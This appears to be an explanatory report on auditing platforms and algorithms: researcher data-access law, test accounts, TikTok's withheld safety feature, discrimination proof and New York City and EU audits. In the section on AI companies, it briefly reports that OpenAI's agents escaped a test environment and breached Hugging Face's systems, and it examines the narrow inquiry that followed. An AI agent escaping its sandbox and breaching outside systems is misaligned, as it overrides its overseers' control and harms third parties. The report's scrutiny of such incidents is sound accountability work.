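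Platforms decide whether to provide public data by allowing scraping, sending it on request or running a research API, and most have chosen an API. Bekavac and Mayer, drawing on a European Commission status report and other studies, describe unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms refuse projects on the grounds that the research doesn't exclusively concern systemic risks in the EU. Some also want to see a draft before publication, which could discourage researchers from reporting critical findings even if the company never asks for a change.

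Contracts for API access can also prohibit scraping. This makes it hard to check whether the API's data is accurate, since the obvious way is to compare it with what the platform shows users. Bekavac and Mayer made this comparison with two test accounts, and acknowledge that their method conflicted with some research terms enough to need a separate justification. A researcher who signs such a contract may therefore have to choose between keeping API access and checking the API's data.

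The Act does not define "publicly accessible" data precisely, so platforms have some freedom to decide which accounts, formats and details count. Bekavac and Mayer use a broad definition that includes any data sent to a user's device with a public post, even if the screen doesn't display it.

The Commission has begun to enforce the rule. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million. Bekavac and Mayer attribute the fine to X's failure to give researchers enough access, but it also penalised X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate advertising archive. On data access, the Commission found that X's terms wrongly stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping.

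In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also breached the data-access rule. It said that their procedures were burdensome and left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The companies can reply and propose changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

Paragraph 4 of Article 40 covers data that is not public, such as records of which users saw a post or the results of a company's own experiments. Detailed rules for access to this data took effect on 29 October 2025. The researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, the need for the data and the plans for protecting it. If satisfied, the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes because it doesn't have the data or because sharing it would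 endanger security or confidential information.

A large advantage of this route over a research API is that a regulator, not the company, decides whether the researcher qualifies. It could also solve the selection problem in data donation, because a company can draw a random sample from all its users. But researchers have to describe the data they want without having seen the company's systems, and they still depend on the company to extract it correctly. Even a cooperative company can make mistakes, as Facebook did with the incomplete dataset it gave academics.

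Neither paragraph expressly protects test accounts. Article 40 gives researchers access to data that already exists, whereas an auditor uses a test account to create new data. The finding against X supports researchers who scrape public pages, but a researcher who sets up an account for a fictional 13-year-old and trains its feed for a week can't rely on it with much confidence. EU law is therefore more helpful for studying what platforms did to real users than for running tests with fictional ones.

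### The UK

The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, had no equivalent to Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to require online services to provide information to independent researchers studying online safety. The 2025 Act does not itself entitle anyone to data, so researchers' rights depend on the regulations ministers make.

In July 2025 Ofcom set out three ways to improve researchers' access to data. The government could clarify how existing law applies to researchers, create a duty to share data, enforced by a regulator, or set up an independent intermediary to handle requests and data. An intermediary would be especially useful for sensitive records, because researchers could analyse them without receiving a copy.

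None of these options directly addresses test accounts. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and as passed it contained no defence for public-interest research. Opening an account under a false name is not obviously unauthorised access, but without such a defence a cautious university has little legal protection to rely on.

### Privacy law and other people's data

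The data protection law that lets people in the EU and UK export their data also restricts what researchers can do with it. A viewing history can reveal someone's health, politics or sexuality, and researchers need explicit consent or a legal exemption for research before using this kind of information.

Donors can consent only for themselves, but their export files and feeds may also contain other people's messages, comments and names. If 500 donors each hand over data involving 200 contacts, the study covers up to 100,000 people who were never asked. Asking them all is rarely practical, and contacting them would reveal that the donor had taken part.

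Researchers can reduce the intrusion by collecting less. Some donation tools process the file on the participant's device and upload only the fields the study needs, such as video addresses and times. Studying exposure to self-harm videos doesn't require private messages. Researchers studying how teenagers encourage each other to view such videos might need those messages, but they would need a much stronger justification for collecting them.

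Browser extensions need similar limits. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) describes Robin, a monitoring tool built at the University of Amsterdam to study personalised news, advertising and health information. The safeguards included a list of permitted websites and a form for justifying additions to it. The paper calls this kind of research "tracking the trackers" and recognises that the researchers had to monitor people in order to study how companies do so.

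Volunteers had agreed to Robin, but people whose posts a scraper collects have agreed only to the platform's terms, which they may not have read. The posts may be public, but a person who complained about an illness to a few dozen followers might not expect to appear in a research database. Reporting only totals protects such people fairly well, but quoting a post usually doesn't, because anyone can search for the words.

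### Tests and inquiries at AI companies

AI companies' terms commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which auditors try to do in many safety tests. Xiao and colleagues report that researchers studying generative AI have begun to receive legal threats similar to those faced by social-media researchers. An auditor who asks a chatbot for dangerous advice may look like a user who wants it, and an automatic ban can end the study before anyone reads the auditor's explanation.

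In late 2026 two companies agreed to give some outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that catalogued agent incidents, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

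OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These agreements give a few evaluators evidence that no outsider could get from the public product. They don't create a right of access, and a company that chooses its evaluators can also decline to renew an agreement. Raji and colleagues warn that an audited company can compromise auditors by selecting and paying them, and through confidentiality agreements that let it hide findings. A ban on vetoes addresses only part of this problem, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked.

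The terms of an inquiry also affect how much it can find. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that it covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

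Three people working for six days, or 18 person-days, could be enough to answer seven narrow questions, but this arrangement is poorly suited to discovering a problem nobody thought to ask about. Without the model, the investigators also could not run an active test, such as repeating the task with different instructions to see whether the breach would happen again.

OpenAI could also redact anything non-public, while Anthropic could make only narrow redactions. Almost everything of interest in a company's internal records is non-public, so readers need to know how much OpenAI removed and from which answers. Confidentiality can be legitimate, especially where details would help an attacker, but the investigators or a third party could decide which details to withhold.

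### Deceiving employers and other users

Paired tests deceive employers because an employer who knew about the test might behave differently. US rules for federally funded research allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Tests for discrimination often meet these conditions, but they still take up people's time.

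If someone spent two minutes on each of the 83,000 applications in Kline and colleagues' experiment, the total would be about 2,800 hours, or roughly 26 hours for each of the 108 companies. That is little time for a large employer, and the study's findings justify it. The same 26 hours would be a serious burden on a shop with one manager. Researchers also have to turn down interview invitations quickly, so that a fictitious applicant doesn't take a real applicant's place.

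Testing hiring software directly avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to read the applications. The test may still affect real people if the software ranks invented and real candidates together, or if the company later trains the software on the test data.

Accounts that pose as minors need more care because a real user might befriend the account, confide in it or try to exploit it. In most studies of recommendations, auditors can avoid such contact by setting the account to private, posting nothing and not replying to messages. An auditor testing whether adults approach children has to allow some contact, and should agree in advance when to stop and whom to tell.

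Software that saves every video can also save illegal images of children, which researchers generally have no right to keep. Before running any test accounts, they need a procedure for reporting such material. The people who label the videos may need protection, since checking thousands of clips about self-harm can be distressing even when they are legal.

A researcher who gives a test account a 13-year-old's birth date deceives the company about a fact that matters mainly for how it treats the account. The company might call this unethical, but the deception seems easy to defend if the test is the only practical way to find out whether the company protects 13-year-olds. Inviting real teenagers to use a feed the researcher expects to harm them is harder to defend, and avoiding that is one of the best reasons to use test accounts.

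An ethics board usually has to review university researchers' plans to experiment on users or collect their data, but companies generally don't need such a review to experiment on their own users. In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' feeds to see whether those users' own posts became more positive or negative. When the results appeared in 2014, critics objected that the users had not knowingly agreed to take part.

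### TikTok's withheld safety feature

In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to stop filling people's feeds with harmful content, but kept about 15 million people, 10% of its US users, on the old version. Bloomberg revealed this in August 2026, using a confidential company document. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, TikTok wanted to know whether people spent less time on the safer feed, and the test ran for up to a year. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, describes the group as 10% of all TikTok users, but 15 million matches only 10% of US users.

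One of the 15 million was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. In March 2023 TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks. It found that 73% had themes its rules allowed, such as sadness or personal struggles, and that almost 10% broke them. According to the review, the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

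New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit, arguing that TikTok had deliberately made the app less safe for these users. TikTok replied in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but that this does not make the platform less safe for them. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) also quotes TikTok as saying that, "like most companies", it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

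TikTok's reply is partly persuasive. Keeping a random group on the old version is the best way to find out whether a safety feature works, and outside researchers would learn a lot from the results. Users in that group got the same feed everyone had before the change. Delaying the feature for all users by several months would have left more people without it but drawn fewer complaints.

But a controlled test is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the new version is better for the people in it. Bloomberg reported that TikTok was testing whether protection would reduce viewing time. The users had not agreed to be in a safety experiment, the group included minors, and a year is a long time to withhold something the company had built to reduce harm. In medicine, a trial like this would normally have independent monitors who could stop it early.

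The group was also far larger than most questions would require. Suppose that people watch for an average of 60 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. By the formula used earlier for test accounts, two equal groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% fall in viewing:

16 × 60² / 0.6² = 160,000 people per group

Detecting a 0.1% fall in viewing time would take 16 million people per group. A group of 15 million therefore makes sense if a company cares about changes of around that size, but TikTok could have measured a 1% change with about a hundredth as many people. It could also have left out anyone under 18, although the results would then have been less informative about teenagers.

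The document does not show that the feature would have saved Chase Nasca's life. Comparing the two groups could show how much the feature reduced teenagers' average exposure to self-harm videos, and TikTok is best placed to do that.

The lawsuit also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users a version of its Algo Refresh tool that did nothing, according to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026). People use the tool to reset their recommendations, often to escape unwanted or harmful videos. Users in the placebo group, including teenagers and children, allegedly believed they had reset their feeds while TikTok compared their viewing time and advertising revenue with those of users who had the working tool.

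A product manager objected in writing that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok nevertheless ran the tests repeatedly in 2023, according to the lawsuit. The company has broadly denied New York's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

If the allegation is true, these users were in one important way worse off than the group that stayed on the old recommender. They thought they had received the help they asked for, so they had less reason to try something else, such as blocking accounts or closing the app. A placebo can separate the effect of a changed feed from the effect of pressing a button, but TikTok could have tested this with adults who had agreed to take part.

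Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, asked TikTok in August to explain why it had included minors and to release its full report on Nasca's death. The public learned of both experiments through confidential documents and a lawsuit. An auditor using test accounts might have noticed that some feeds were more harmful than others, but would probably have attributed the difference to chance, since nobody outside the company knew which accounts were in which group.

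## What regulators and courts need as proof

Regulators and courts have to apply a legal rule to a named company, and how much proof they need depends on the decision they are making. A regulator can open an investigation on fairly little evidence, because it can then demand the company's records. To impose a fine, it needs enough evidence to survive an appeal. In most US civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

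### What a finding must contain

No statute lists what an outside study must contain. The table shows what a regulator or court would usually need from each study design, and how a company could object if it were missing.

| Design | What the finding needs | The company's objection without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active audit | Documented inputs: every profile, prompt and action, with dates and saved outputs | Nobody can check what produced the result |
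| Active audit | Controls that differ in one respect and run at the same time | Something else caused the difference |
| Active audit | Repeat runs | The result was chance |
| Active audit | A link to real users | Nobody uses the product this way |
| Passive monitoring | A known population from which the sample came | The volunteers were unusual |
| Passive monitoring | Coverage: what the data leave out | The missing cases would change the result |
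| Passive monitoring | Valid labels, with a measured error rate | The software mislabelled harmless content |
| Passive monitoring | A way to rule out other causes | Users' own choices explain the pattern |

If a law forbids a practice outright, one well-documented case may prove a breach, and the number of people affected matters mainly for the penalty. The authority also needs evidence of scale when a law concerns risks to society as a whole, as parts of the EU's Digital Services Act do.

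The hardest part of an active audit is usually linking its results to real users. Suppose test accounts scripted to linger on sad videos soon get feeds full of self-harm content. The auditor could use donated viewing histories to estimate how many real teenagers linger in the same way. Those histories would need reliable labels for the scripted behaviour, but not for self-harm.

When US federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence, they can ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. A study that used a language model to label 30,000 videos therefore needs people to check a sample of the labels to estimate the error rate.

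### When testers can sue

US federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a housing tester can meet this requirement without ever having wanted the apartment. The ruling did not address testers who apply for jobs.

Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked Havens Realty about apartments near Richmond, Virginia, and the company told her it had none. It told R. Kent Willis, a white tester, that it had vacancies. The Fair Housing Act forbids lying to "any person" because of race about whether housing is available. Coleman could sue, whether or not she intended to rent, because she alleged that Havens had lied to her. Havens had told Willis the truth, so he could not sue as a tester.

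The Court also let the fair-housing group behind the tests sue, because it claimed that Havens's practices had impaired its counselling work and drained its resources. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court called *Havens* an unusual case and said that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. A campaign group therefore probably can't sue a platform just because the group paid for an audit.

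*Havens* applies poorly to many algorithm audits because they use invented applicants. Coleman was a real person who received false information, whereas a low score for an invented résumé injures no one. A tester who applies under their own name has a stronger claim, though the right to truthful information comes from the housing statute, and other laws may not grant it. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let employment testers sue, but that ruling binds only courts in three states.

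Auditors without standing can still give their results to someone who has it, such as a rejected applicant or a government agency.

### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

US discrimination law recognises two main kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant treated someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. In a disparate-impact claim, the claimant must show that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, but need not prove intent.

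Paired tests suit disparate-treatment claims because the two test cases differ only in the protected trait. Disparate-impact claims need records of real people, since the harm may come from other inputs that differ between groups. The hospital software that predicted medical costs would have passed a paired test on race, and the disparity showed up only in patient records.

One case used both kinds of evidence. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a $365,000 settlement in 2023 between the tutoring company iTutorGroup and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to the EEOC's complaint, a woman the company had rejected got an interview after reapplying with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, in effect a paired test with one pair. The EEOC also alleged that the software had rejected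 more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, which no number of test applications could have shown.

Most rejected applicants don't have such clear evidence of intent. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that he said used its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claim continue.

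The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, published an opinion calling the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. In the office's view, such liability should cover only practices "that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted in Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

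Under the traditional approach, the claimant has to show that a specific policy caused a significant disparity. The employer then has to show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under the opinion, the policy would only have to be rational, convenient or helpful. The claimant would need stronger proof that the policy itself caused the disparity, and would also need an alternative that works equally well.

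Civil rights advocates fear that the DOJ opinion will make discrimination harder to prove, as Hill (2026) reports in *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so private claimants can still sue, though with less help from the EEOC. The agency has sent a proposal to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

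A claimant who had to meet the stricter standard would need more than hiring statistics. The best evidence might come from rerunning the employer's tool on the same real applicants. Removing one input, such as postcode, would show how much of the hiring gap it caused, and running a different model would show whether an equally accurate alternative had a smaller gap. This combines historical records with an active test, but it requires access to the tool and the applicants' files.

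State law may matter more as federal enforcement shrinks. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California regulators are scrutinizing screening software more closely. The state's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, preserving evidence a claimant might need.

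### New York City's bias audits

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021), which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, makes the clearest choice between the two designs. The audits use historical data by default, and an employer that has used a tool for three years and has enough data may not rely on test data.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

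impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the EEOC's "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparity that needs explaining. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although someone might use the figure to sue under another law.

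If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity at the employer's real cut-off. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 45% of that group and 55% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, about 7.8% of the first group and 12.2% of the second get interviews, and the ratio falls to 0.64.

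For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with published audit reports and 13 with the required notices to applicants. These low numbers do not prove that employers are breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet that definition. A company with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't, so the published ratios may look better than those of hiring tools in general.

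*Auditing the Audits: Lessons for Algorithmic Accountability* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits in 44 reports from the law's first 16 months. It found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the source was unclear in the rest.

Some of the test data were worthless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores provided no information about the hiring tool. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

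Historical data had problems too. Employers may pool their records, and several companies using the same vendor's tools published seemingly identical results. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

The audits also left out many applicants whose race or sex was unknown. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them might belong to group A, that group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

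selected from A / (applicants from A + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected from A + x) / (applicants from A + x)

The city's own worked example shows how much missing demographic data can matter. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84. According to a note, it also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

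Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the published ratios with enough information could have been below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That share can be high even when low ratios are rare, because an audit can easily contain 20 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one (1 − 0.96²⁰). When a group is small, a single selection can also change its ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

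The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department.

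An employer can be fined up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year without an audit could cost about $546,500 if the city imposes the fines. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained staff, money and a research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

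Historical data were a sensible default because they show how real applicants fared. But the law would produce better evidence if it also required a paired test, in which the same files are sent to the tool under different names. This test costs little and would show whether the tool responds to signals of race or sex.

### Europe's yearly platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with each of the Act's obligations, including those on risk assessment, recommender systems, advertising and the protection of minors, and recommends changes where a platform does not comply. The platforms send the reports to the European Commission and publish versions without confidential material.

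The Commission's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no numerical thresholds. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how auditors applied those words in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Obligation | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
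|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in identifying minors, without figures | Accepted the age users stated; Meta shows minors no ads | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
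| Target no ads using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on contracts that make advertisers responsible | Tested a filter for forbidden keywords |

These methods test different things. A settings menu can exist without changing what users see, and an advertiser who can't select "depression" may still reach depressed people through their other interests. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, considers YouTube's before-and-after check the most robust of the recommender audits, but Solarova and colleagues object that it did not measure the size of the effect. Chapman also reports that X's auditor had to abandon planned tests because it lacked resources.

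TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that the evidence was insufficient, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar gaps. This gives auditors an incentive to express fewer doubts, because the platforms that choose and pay them may prefer auditors who do. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, class these auditors as "internal" because they have a contract with the platform. Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that traditional audit firms might impose their own standard procedures on the new field.

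Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audits, so the confidential parts may contain better tests, and later audits may have improved. But the methods in the public versions come from financial auditing, in which a control that works on the day of the inspection will probably work the next day. That is less likely for a recommender, because it keeps changing.

They propose adding behavioural tests to these audits' existing checks on matters such as security and governance. In their example, test accounts aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 follow the same interests for 20 days. If minors do not see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

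The design is good, but the decision rule is bad because it treats the lack of a significant difference between minors and adults as evidence of a violation. Small audits seldom find significant differences, so an auditor who ran three accounts per group would accuse almost any platform. A platform that profiled neither group would also fail, while one that profiled minors somewhat less than adults would pass, although the law forbids profiling minors at all. A better test would compare minors with different interests and check whether their ads differ accordingly. The earlier audit of TikTok advertising did this, but its minor accounts saw too few formal ads, so a regulator would need many more accounts.

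Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that auditors have to build new software for each platform, that scripted accounts behave unnaturally, and that other teams have had trouble reproducing results. A regulator could use such a test to decide where to demand internal data, even if the test alone would not support a fine.

### Why claimants struggle to obtain evidence

People who sue over an algorithm usually know only what it decided about them. A rejected job applicant can't see other applicants' scores and often can't run the tool again. The employer may not have the model if it bought the service from another company, and courts are more reluctant to order disclosure from a company that isn't a party to the case.

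*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which claimants have to explain why they need access before a court will order it, but often can't do so without information that only the company has. The company can also argue that disclosure would expose trade secrets or users' private data, or cost too much. Meanwhile, the company may replace the model that made the decision.

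Defendants in 24 criminal proceedings sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In one of the refusals, a California court reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method. A New Jersey court granted access in 2021, after the defence pointed to a flaw that an audit had found in the code of a different DNA program. That program's published description had not revealed the flaw, and the auditors could examine its code only because another court had ordered disclosure.

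Stewart studied 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those that had ended, claimants succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%) when they had at least some access to evidence, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when they had none.

The gap exaggerates what access would achieve, and Stewart says it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The sample includes published enforcement actions, which agencies usually announce after winning or settling. One person classified all the cases and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, but such claims are stronger to begin with. Among the cases without access, 11 had ended and 17 were still unresolved.

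Access to evidence is also not enough when a legal rule protects the defendant. All six platform cases in the sample failed despite full access to evidence, because US law shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

Stewart proposes that people have a right to test decisions made about them. A rejected borrower could submit the same application with a higher income or a different address and check whether the answer changed, without seeing the model. For higher-risk systems, a licensed representative would run the tests.

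The interface would let individuals run a cheap paired test before they had to hire a lawyer. But the results would not show how the system treats other people, so they could not prove a disparate-impact claim. The company would run the interface and could return false answers. Repeated tests could also help applicants game the system or competitors copy it.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges deciding requests for access in disputes already in court. The test considers what the legal claim requires, whether the request is proportionate and whether another kind of access would do. A company might provide user logs and let the claimant's expert query the model instead of handing over source code. The right substitute depends on the claim, since queries may be enough to measure a gap between groups but not to detect false answers. The expert also needs time and computing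 power, which a single claimant may not be able to afford.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, lets a court order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. This could help the family of someone whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. It would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program, because the directive covers only injury, property damage and lost data.
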